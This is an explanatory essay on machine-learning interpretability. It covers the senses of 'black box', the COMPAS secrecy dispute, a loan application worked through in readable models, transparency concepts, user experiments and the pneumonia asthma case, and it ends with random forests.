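# Are machine learning algorithms necessarily black boxes? Human interpretability and software testing

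## What a machine learning model is and three meanings of "black box"

Machine learning algorithms are not necessarily black boxes. Some produce models that fit on an index card and that a nurse or a judge can work through by hand. Others produce neural networks with billions of numbers, whose computation nobody can yet follow in full. Testers can check both kinds, since a test needs only inputs, outputs and a way to tell whether an output is right.

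Machine learning derives a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained*, a guide to the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending, compares the examples to a big spreadsheet. Some columns hold features of past defendants, such as age and number of prior arrests, and another holds the outcome, for instance whether police arrested the person again within two years. Training is the procedure that uses these rows to set the weights, which are numbers that determine how much each feature counts.

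Four parts of a machine learning system are easy to confuse. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns the training data into a model. The *training data* are the rows of the spreadsheet. The *model* is a function that takes a new input (a person's features, an image, a question) and returns an output. The fourth part is the *code that runs the model*. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* explains that a developer can hide the algorithm, the data or the model, and often hides the model because the algorithm tends to be public.

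A programmer learns less from reading a neural network's code than from reading the code of ordinary software. The code of a payroll program contains the rule for computing overtime, so a programmer can read it there. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and it looks much the same whether the network spots dogs or drafts letters, because the difference is in the weights.

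This is why a learning algorithm that everyone in the field understands can produce a model that nobody understands. The usual algorithm for neural networks is gradient descent. It starts from arbitrary weights and measures the model's error on the training data. For each weight it then computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

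> new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Here η is a small step size, and the procedure repeats until the error stops falling. Logistic regression uses a fixed formula to convert a weighted sum of features into a probability. With five features, gradient descent fits six numbers, and a person can tell what each one does. The same procedure fits billions of numbers in a large network, few of which mean anything on their own.

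Conversely, a complicated algorithm can produce a very simple model. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) defended this point in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* against staff of Northpointe, which owns the criminal risk score COMPAS. Northpointe's staff had objected that branch and bound, a search method that discards whole groups of candidate rules once it can show that none of them could be the best, is neither simple nor interpretable. Rudin, Wang and Coker replied with a rule that such a search had found. It predicts arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior crimes, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. They wrote that only the complexity of the model matters, whatever algorithm produced it.

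That seems right if the question is how the model reached an output. It is less right if the question is why training produced these weights and not others, because the answer also depends on the algorithm and the data. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite a similar distinction by Søgaard between not knowing why a network returns a given output and not knowing why its weights have their values. Most complaints about black boxes are about the output, and therefore about the model.

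### Where the term comes from

Electrical engineers used the idea of a black box before it had that name. In 1921 Franz Breisig characterized circuits with two pairs of terminals by their voltage equations alone, ignoring the wiring in between. The name spread from the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where engineers working on radar during the Second World War housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures. In the same years Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), was designing an antiaircraft predictor. He came to treat the enemy pilot similarly, as something whose next move one could predict from a record of inputs and outputs.

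W. Ross Ashby, another of the early cyberneticians, devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to black boxes. He imagined a sealed device of alien origin. An experimenter flips its switches, presses its buttons and writes down what happens, and can learn about the device only from that record. Claude Shannon had shown that indefinitely many different circuits can produce the same outward behavior, so the experimenter can establish what the box does without learning how it does it. In 1963 the philosopher Mario Bunge built a formal theory of black boxes in which the inside of the box was irrelevant by design.

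Software testing uses "black box" more in Bunge's sense than in Ashby's, because a tester who runs a program against its specification (the statement of what it should do) could often open the source code but chooses not to. Wiener contrasted black boxes with white boxes, meaning systems built to a known structural plan. This older vocabulary fits machine learning badly, because engineers build a neural network to a known plan and can print every weight in it, but may still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

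### Hidden, opaque, or ignored on purpose

People now use "black box" in three senses. A model is *hidden* from a person who has no access to its internals. It is *opaque* to a person who cannot understand its internals even with full access to them. In *black-box testing*, the tester chooses and judges tests using only the inputs, outputs and specification, whether or not the internals are available.

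The philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder distinguish all three meanings. They trace the idea of opacity to Paul Humphreys, who in 2004 described computer simulations with more steps than a human could inspect. They note that this opacity affects every user equally, whereas restricted access affects only outsiders. Black-boxing as a method means deliberately ignoring details that do not matter for the researcher's purpose.

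Other writers combine two of the senses. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who campaigns for readable models, defines a black box in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* as a formula that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. This is reasonable for her purpose, since a defendant who faces a score cannot tell how it was calculated in either case. But the two problems need different remedies, because disclosing a secret formula does not make it less complicated.

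In a well-known sociological typology, Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Secrecy corresponds to "hidden", and the third kind to "opaque". Technical illiteracy depends on the reader. Someone who doesn't know what a weighted sum is can't follow a logistic regression, even though the model is simple and a short course would fix the problem. The usual definition of an interpretable model allows for this by requiring that a *suitably informed* person can follow it. Burrell has no counterpart to black-box testing because she was listing obstacles to understanding, whereas black-box testers choose to ignore the internals.

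A model can be hidden, opaque, both or neither. The two readable examples in the table are scorecards, which assign points to a handful of items and add them up. One is 2HELPS2B, which hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of seizures from a brain-wave recording. Rudin prints the whole scorecard, which has six items (five worth one point and one worth two) and a row that converts the total into a percentage.

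| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden** | A secret scorecard, such as COMPAS if its owner's description is accurate | A large model behind a paid interface, such as those that power ChatGPT |
| **Visible** | A published scorecard, such as 2HELPS2B | An open-weight neural network, whose developer lets anyone download the weights |

Black-box testing works in all four cells. Researchers checked 2HELPS2B on 2,111 patients from several hospitals. Its points are public, but this kind of check needs only the predicted risks and a record of who had seizures. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a four-year retrospective study at a New Mexico jail, measures the predictive accuracy of a score whose weights are secret. A customer of a paid model can send it questions and grade the answers, and somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model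 can do the same without looking at the weights. The cells differ in how freely the tester can choose inputs. An outsider cannot run COMPAS on an invented defendant and has to use the scores of real ones.

Security researchers use terms that don't match the categories in the table. They call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows the model's weights. Such an attacker can compute how each small change in the input would shift the output, much as gradient descent does for each small change in a weight, and use this to find an altered image that looks unchanged to a person but that the model misclassifies. The attacker doesn't need to understand the network to do this. An open-weight network is therefore a white box in this sense, even though it remains a black box to anyone who wants a reason for its output. Scientific American similarly uses "glass box" for systems whose algorithms,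 data and model are all open to view, but adds that researchers still call aspects of such systems black boxes.

### COMPAS and the case of Glenn Rodríguez

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime, and US courts, jails and parole boards use it. The scores rest on a questionnaire of 137 items. Northpointe combines answers into subscales such as "history of violence" and then adds up the subscales and two ages, each multiplied by a weight. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce the formula for the violent-crime score from the company's own guide. With the weights numbered, it reads:

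> score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide doesn't give the values of the weights, and it lists the items in each subscale without explaining how to combine them. This score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. With the missing numbers, a defense lawyer could compute a client's score on paper. The scale for pretrial release has the same form. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes it as a weighted linear combination of risk factors, with weights from a statistical analysis. Rudin and colleagues do not count COMPAS as machine learning, since it grew out of years of sociological research, and they report that much shorter rules predict rearrest about as well. The difference between a hidden model and an opaque one is the same whether or not COMPAS counts as machine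 learning.

Rudin and colleagues used data from Broward County, Florida, to test whether the printed formula is the real one. They looked for people whose current arrest was their first and who had no known criminal history. For these people every other term in the sum should be at its minimum, so the lowest scores at each age should show the age term by itself. According to the guide that term is a straight line, but they found that its slope became less steep with age. The general (not specifically violent) score fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.033 a year from there to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Northpointe replied that the guide contained an informal description for practitioners and that variable transformations were beyond its scope, but Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the description was an equation.

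The reconstruction assumes that the data contain a lowest-risk person at nearly every age, which nobody outside the company can fully check. If the assumption holds, COMPAS is still a sum, with a bent line for age instead of a straight one, and a person could still read it. The secrecy has led to a dispute over what the sum contains. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made COMPAS notorious, sorted defendants into three broad age bands and concluded that being Black raised a person's score even after accounting for criminal history and sex. Rudin and colleagues think that the crude age bands produced this result, and that race has at most a weak effect after properly accounting for age and criminal history. Both teams used largely the same county records, and seeing the formula would do much to settle the dispute.

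Northpointe responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that every agency using its instruments already has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS at his sentencing. The state supreme court rejected his claims in 2016, but it required reports sent to sentencing judges to state that the company had invoked the tool's proprietary nature to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors. The same model is therefore visible to its owner and, according to Northpointe, to its customers, but hidden from the defendant.

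*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion article in The New York Times, illustrates this with the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner at the Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York. The parole board turned him down in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, and the article attributes the decision to a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the inputs. Because the company kept the weights secret, he could not show how the mistake had affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it. The next year he returned to the board with the same score, argued that he should be released despite it, and won parole. He left prison in mid-May 2017.

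The newspaper account shows only that one entry was wrong, whereas Rudin claims that a miscalculated score caused the denial of parole. Without the weights, nobody can tell whether the correct entry would have lowered the score, let alone by enough to change the board's decision. Anyone with a published scorecard can work out an error's exact effect in seconds. If a doctor using 2HELPS2B wrongly ticks "prior seizure" for a patient whose true total is 2, the total becomes 3 and the estimated risk rises from 26.9% to 50%.

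Mistakes of this kind are probably common. Rudin calculates that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a questionnaire of 137 items has about a 75% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁷, which treats the errors as independent). Many of those errors would not affect a given score. For the 26 items behind the violent-crime score, the same calculation gives about a 23% chance of at least one error.

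The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts should not let developers withhold such details from defendants as trade secrets. The Times article proposes a protective order, which would let the defense examine the secret but not pass it on. Such an order would have given Rodríguez the weights he needed to work out the effect of the wrong entry, but for a large neural network it would give the defense several billion numbers.

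## Models a person can read

Lenders have long relied on models simple enough to work through by hand, so a loan application is a convenient example (the figures are invented). The applicant is 27, has made one late payment in the past two years, and spends 45% of her income on existing debts. The lender estimates the probability that she will repay and approves the loan if the estimate is at least 85%.

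### One loan application in four models

As a *scorecard*, the lender's model might look like this:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | none: +2; one: −1; two or more: −3 |
| Share of income spent on debts | under 20%: +2; 20–39%: +1; 40% or more: 0 |
| Age | under 30: +1; 30 or over: +2 |

Her points are −1, 0 and +1, so her total s is 0. The lender converts the total into a probability with the formula that logistic regression uses:

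> p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, so she needs two more points. She will gain three when the late payment is more than two years old. Cutting her debts to under 20% of her income would gain her two. Cutting them to 30% would gain her only one, as will turning 30, but both changes together would get her the loan.

Training sets the points. Typically, logistic regression finds a weight for each range in the table, and the developer rounds the weights to whole numbers. Real credit scores work much like this. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the best-known American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression on features divided into ranges, and gives interpretability as a reason.

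A *decision tree* asks a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. Here is one with four end points, or leaves:

- Any late payment in the past two years?
  - If no: do debts take 50% of income or more? No: 95%. Yes: 75%.
  - If yes: do debts take less than 20% of income? Yes: 88%. No: 54%.

The applicant answers "yes" and then "no", which gives her a 54% probability of repaying. Training sets the questions and their cut-off values, and the percentage at each leaf is the share of past borrowers there who repaid. To find out what would change the decision, she can go back up the tree and take the other branch at each question. Debts under 20% of her income would put her at 88%, and a clean record would put her at 95%. Cutting her debts to 30% of her income would change nothing here, though it would raise her probability on the scorecard. Getting older would also change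 nothing, because this tree has no question about age.

A *rule list* is a chain of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies:

1. If there are two or more late payments, 35%.
2. Otherwise, if debts take less than 20% of income, 91%.
3. Otherwise, if there is one late payment, 58%.
4. Otherwise, 90%.

Rule 3 applies to her, so the lender refuses. Training sets the conditions, their order and the percentages. The order matters because rule 3 applies only to people who satisfy neither rule 1 nor rule 2. She could get approval if she had a clean record, which would take her past rule 3 to rule 4, or if she satisfied rule 2.

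A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, is a sum like the scorecard, but it has a curve for each feature instead of a few steps. The general form is

> s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

where β₀ is a starting value and each f is a learned curve. The same formula as before turns s into a probability. This is what the curve for age might look like at five points:

| Age | 20 | 27 | 30 | 40 | 62 and over |
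|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to s | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

If 80% of past borrowers repaid, the starting value is about 1.4, the logarithm of odds of 4 to 1. The applicant's late payment contributes −0.9, her debts −0.3 and her age −0.2. The total is 0, which again gives a probability of 50%. She needs a total of about 1.73 to reach 85%. A clean record would contribute +0.7 instead of −0.9, bringing her total to 1.6, or 83%. If she also reduced her debts to 40% of her income, where that curve stands at −0.1, her total would be 1.8 and the lender would approve. Turning 30 would add only 0.1 here, compared with a full point on the scorecard, because the curve doesn't jump at that age.

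All four models reject her loan application, but the change that would get her approved differs from model to model. Quite different models can fit the same data about equally well, so advice such as "clear your record and you will get the loan" describes the lender's model and may be a poor guide to who actually repays.

### Giving the reasons for a refusal

The scorecard also shows the main reasons for the refusal. One way to find them is to compare her points with the maximum for each feature. She is 3 points short on late payments, 2 on debts and 1 on age, so the reasons rank in that order.

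The order of the reasons depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose most applicants have heavy debts, and the average applicant gets 0.6 points for late payments, 0.3 for debts and 1.7 for age. Compared with the average, she is 1.6 points short on late payments, 0.3 on debts and 0.7 on age, so age moves ahead of debts. Even when everyone can see the whole model and agrees on the arithmetic, someone still has to choose a baseline to identify "the main reasons".

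US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model they use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Saying that she failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and more than four are unlikely to help. The commentary allows the lender to choose them by comparing her with the average applicant, or with applicants who only just passed. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the name of the agency that supplied it, the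 credit score the lender used and the key factors behind that score.

This is less than a scorecard can show. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her or what would reverse the decision, so a notice may just list "late payments". A lender with an opaque model has the same duty but needs a post-hoc explanation to meet it.

Regulation B also restricts the use of age. A statistically sound scoring system may include age only if applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well on that factor as the most favored younger group. With the GAM, an examiner can check this by looking at one curve.

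### How training finds the trees and the curves

The classic method for building decision trees is CART, short for *Classification and Regression Trees*, the title of a 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. CART is greedy: at each step it picks the question that looks best and never revisits that choice. Questions are commonly compared using the Gini index, the probability that two borrowers drawn at random from a group had different outcomes. For a group in which a share q repaid, it equals 2q(1 − q).

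Suppose 800 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid. The Gini index is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The question about late payments splits them into 600 with a clean record, of whom 550 repaid, and 400 others, of whom 250 repaid. The groups' indices are 0.153 and 0.469, which average 0.279 when weighted by group size. CART does this calculation for every feature and every possible cut-off, keeps the question with the lowest average, and repeats the process within each group. Finally, it prunes branches that add little.

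The greedy method can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of fixed-rate and variable-rate borrowers in the north and in the south, and the only ones who default are fixed-rate borrowers in the north and variable-rate borrowers in the south. Neither region nor rate type alone helps predict default, so CART would score both poorly as a first question. A tree that used both would separate defaulters from the rest perfectly.

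Optimal sparse trees avoid this problem because the algorithm compares whole trees. They are an instance of a general recipe that Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give for readable models: among the models allowed, find the one with the smallest value of

> average error on the training data + C × penalty for being hard to read

For a tree, the penalty can be the number of leaves. With C at 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects the prediction for more than 1% of the training borrowers. There are too many trees to try them all, so the algorithm uses branch and bound, the search method that produced the three-line arrest rule in the COMPAS dispute. It drops a partial tree as soon as the errors and leaf penalty from its finished branches alone exceed the total for the best complete tree found so far.

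*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) includes one such method, GOSDT, in a comparison of sixteen kinds of readable model. It describes GOSDT's trees as smaller than CART-style trees and competitive in accuracy, but reports that methods which enforce this kind of simplicity take significantly longer to train. GOSDT also needs yes-or-no features, so someone has to divide age and debt into ranges first. The proof of optimality covers only the given training data and the chosen C, so a different sample of borrowers could produce a different tree.

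An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves are built from thousands of small trees. Training starts with flat curves. The algorithm fits a small tree to the model's remaining errors, using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of that tree to the feature's curve. It then does the same for each of the other features and cycles through all of them many times. These repeated passes let an EBM correct its earlier steps, whereas CART cannot revise its first split.

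Because each tree uses a single feature, the trees for age add up to one curve for age, and the developer can then discard the trees. Ordinary boosted trees mix several features in each tree, so the developer can't reduce them to curves this way. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues repeat the training on many random resamples of the data and average the results, which also shows how much each curve varies from sample to sample.

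A plain GAM cannot represent a case in which the effect of one feature depends on another, such as when a late payment matters more for young borrowers. Caruana and colleagues therefore search the remaining errors for pairs of features that help jointly, and add the best few as two-feature terms, each shown as a heat map. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that these terms make the model harder to read, because a prediction no longer divides into one contribution per feature and no single plot shows the full effect of age. The paper proposes drawing separate curves for separate groups instead, such as one for borrowers with late payments and one for those without. In its user study, 25 people answered questions more accurately from such curves than from heat maps. The study was small and run by the inventors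 of the alternative, but its result fits the common experience that lines are easier to read than colored grids.

### Three senses of transparency

So far "readable" has meant that a person can do the calculation and see what each part contributes. Lipton, a computer scientist, distinguished these two properties and added a third. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A learning algorithm has *algorithmic transparency* if we understand how training behaves and can prove, for example, that it will arrive at a unique solution. Such proofs exist for linear models, but Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem.

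The small loan scorecard passes all three tests if its features mean what they seem to mean. Larger or messier models pass some and fail others, even when they are of a type people usually call interpretable.

A linear model with thousands of features is too large for a person to calculate by hand, though each weight may be easy to explain and training may have a unique solution. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model of this size, with 4,456 terms, to predict which hospital patients would return within 30 days of going home. For each patient, they sorted the terms by how much each added to the risk, and often fewer than 100 terms mattered. One patient had a predicted probability of 93%, and the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays: 40 in all, 19 in the past twelve months, 10 in the past six and 4 in the past three. A doctor can therefore check why the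 model ranks this patient so high, but checking all 4,456 terms for absurdities would take much longer.

Correlated features can make the weights misleading even in a short model. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated and no other feature identifies them, vaccination stands in for vulnerability. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) trained a linear model of apartment prices that gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, since it already counted floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms separately. A person can easily compute such a model's output and correctly state how each weight affects it, but would be wrong to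 conclude that adding a room makes an apartment cheaper.

A tree with hundreds of leaves fails in a different way. A balanced tree with 512 leaves reaches each decision in only nine questions, so anybody can follow one borrower's path and explain one refusal. But a regulator who wants to know whether any branch treats older applicants worse has to inspect hundreds of paths. For this reason, Lipton suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that with a very large number of simple rules, a person could not work out the decision by thought alone. Lipton concludes that linear models, rules and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a big enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

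Later authors have revised Lipton's scheme, not always for the better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. A sum of two anonymous features, labeled only V1 and V2, is a counterexample, because it is easy to compute by hand even though its parts have no known meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses "algorithmic transparency" for understanding how the model produces an output, whereas Lipton meant understanding how training produces the model. Billa and colleagues assign each kind of model one main sense, with linear models and EBMs under decomposability and trees under simulatability. This is a sensible rule of thumb for small models, but Lipton's examples show that it can fail for big ones.

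### Does "interpretable" mean anything precise?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few features, makes a model interpretable. She also argued that people usually want interpretability in order to do something else, such as justify a decision or prevent discrimination, and should pursue those aims directly, since reading the model is only one way to achieve them.

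One reply is to define interpretability for a particular user and task instead of seeking a single meaning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator asking why one person was denied a loan needs something different from a data scientist debugging the model. They argue that users' behavior, rather than the modeler's intuition, should decide what counts as interpretable. Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare the choice to picking a measure of accuracy. Nobody has found a single correct measure, so people choose one that suits the problem. Researchers can also use test questions to measure Lipton's senses of interpretability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves when one of its variables changes. The share of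 correct answers measured simulatability and decomposability.

This answers the first half of Krishnan's objection reasonably well. "A loan officer can compute this score in two minutes and name the largest shortfall" is a precise claim, and timing a loan officer could refute it. The drawback is that "this model is interpretable" is incomplete until the speaker adds for whom and for what. The second half of her objection still largely holds. A lender can compare approval rates between groups without reading the model, and whether reading it helps people make better decisions is an empirical question.

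### Experiments with visible models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues investigated that question in four experiments, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in the main groups saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with all eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw a black box.

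The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and in a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, they judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers included the last two apartments because the model would overprice them. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced them because it added value for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

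People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so it was simulatable in practice as well as in theory. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did (p = 0.5). They would have done better, on average, by copying the model, which was more accurate than they were. On the invented apartment, people who could see the weights corrected the model's excessive price less than people who could not (p = 0.003). On the real one, both groups' estimates were about equally far from the prediction, but those who saw the weights ended up further from the true selling price.

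A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave nearly the same results. In both experiments, people who used the visible eight-feature model had the most trouble guessing its predictions and made the least accurate price estimates of their own. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had registered in advance.

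In the third experiment, about 1,000 people gave a price before seeing the model and could then revise it. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. People with the visible two-feature model moved no further than people with the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at catching the model's mistakes.

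The researchers suspected that seeing the weights had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that committing to a price first had made them look properly. They tested the first idea in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Again, people who saw the weights corrected the model less, but this difference largely disappeared among those who saw the warning.

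The participants were members of the public using one linear model on one kind of problem, and experienced loan officers might behave differently. The experiments also tested only one use of a readable model, which is to show people the weights during each decision. Another use is to study the model before anyone relies on it. The researchers did this when they designed their traps. They saw from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and invented an apartment to exploit that weakness. They acknowledge that finding such a weakness in a black box would have been harder.

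### Asthma and the pneumonia models

The best-known case of catching an error by reading a model comes from a 1990s project on pneumonia. Doctors wanted to know which patients they could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model for predicting which patients would die, using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers trained the models on a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. They judged each model by the share of its predicted survivors who died, and all eight were within one percentage point of each other.

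One method in the project produced rules that people could read. According to Caruana and colleagues, it learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthmatics, whose lower risk depended on that care.

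Held-out accuracy could not reveal this. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care and survived at the same high rate. A model that gave asthmatics a low risk was therefore right about the test patients, and correcting it would have made its score slightly worse. The model was wrong for the doctors' purpose because they needed to know who would be in danger at home, while the data showed only who died after the usual hospital treatment. Every patient in the data was an inpatient, so no split into training and test sets could have tested predictions of risk at home.

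The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. The researchers assumed that these had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew of ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. But they decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what other patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received faster treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could change.

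On one dataset, that caution meant giving up considerable accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on that dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the data from the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

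In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to those 14,199 patients with additive models, keeping the original division into 9,847 training and 4,352 test patients. They compared these with logistic regression and with two opaque methods that combine many trees:

| Model | AUC on held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 |
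| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with ten two-feature terms | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the readable models scored highest. Caruana and colleagues did not retest the old neural networks, which, going by the earlier figure, would have scored about the same as the best additive model. Part of the gain over logistic regression came from learning the shapes of the curves from the data. The logistic regression used age and laboratory values that medical experts had divided into ranges, and when the researchers gave the larger additive model the same ranges, its score fell by about 0.01.

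That model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look at the plot of each one. The plot for asthma shows the lowered risk immediately. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without touching the other terms. The plots also show lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns that the researchers of the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive treatment.

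Another plot revealed a quirk in the records. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where no patient has a recorded rate. The database stores a zero for both normal and unmeasured values, and 91% of patients have a zero for heart rate. A doctor could easily have misread the flat stretch as evidence that heart rate doesn't matter within that range.

Readers needed medical knowledge to see which patterns in the plots were wrong, such as the one in which asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia. When that knowledge does not explain a pattern, readers can only guess at its cause. The curve for age, for example, has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues speculate that the first reflects retirement and a change of health insurance. They suggest that the second may reflect doctors treating the very old differently or may be an accident of the data, but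 they cannot tell which from the model.

In a later talk, Caruana (2017) described a hypothetical medical model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and argued that it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case supports him on finding such errors, but correcting them is harder. Deleting the asthma term stops the model from counting asthma as protection, but an expert who redraws the term has to guess how high the risk should be, because the data contain no asthmatics whom doctors treated at home.

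## How a model becomes too complex to read

An opaque model can consist entirely of simple parts. A random forest contains only decision trees, and a basic neural network contains only weighted sums and a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Small versions of both, applied to the same invented loan application as before, can show how a model becomes unreadable. The applicant is 27, has one late payment, spends 45% of her income on debts, and needs an 85% estimated chance of repaying.

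### From one tree to hundreds

A single tree can change a lot when the sample of past borrowers changes. A *random forest* reduces this sensitivity. The learning algorithm trains hundreds of trees, each on its own random sample of the borrowers. It usually lets each split choose from only a few randomly selected features so that the trees differ. The forest then averages the trees' percentages or, if the trees return a class such as "approve", takes a majority vote.

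Here is a forest of three trees, the first of which is the four-leaf tree from the earlier example:

| | Questions and leaves | Her result |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | Any late payment? If no: debts 50% or more? (no: 95%, yes: 75%). If yes: debts under 20%? (yes: 88%, no: 54%) | 54% |
| Tree 2 | Debts under 40%? If yes: 90%. If no: age under 30? (yes: 50%, no: 72%) | 50% |
| Tree 3 | Any late payment? If no: 93%. If yes: age under 25? (yes: 40%, no: 61%) | 61% |

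The average is 55%, so the lender refuses the loan. With Tree 1 alone, a clean record would get her the loan. In the forest, it raises her average to only 79%, because Tree 2 doesn't use late payments. Cutting her debts to under 20% of her income would raise the average to 80%, and turning 30 would raise it to 62%. None of these changes is enough alone. She needs a clean record, and she must also either cut her debts to under 40% of her income, for an average of 93%, or turn 30, for an average of 87%.

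None of the three trees contains that rule. To find it, a reader has to go through the combinations of one leaf from each tree. There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, though some cannot occur, since the same person cannot have a clean record in Tree 1 and a late payment in Tree 3. Ten trees with four leaves each have over a million combinations. A developer could in principle rewrite a forest as one equivalent tree, but nobody could read the result for a forest of realistic size.

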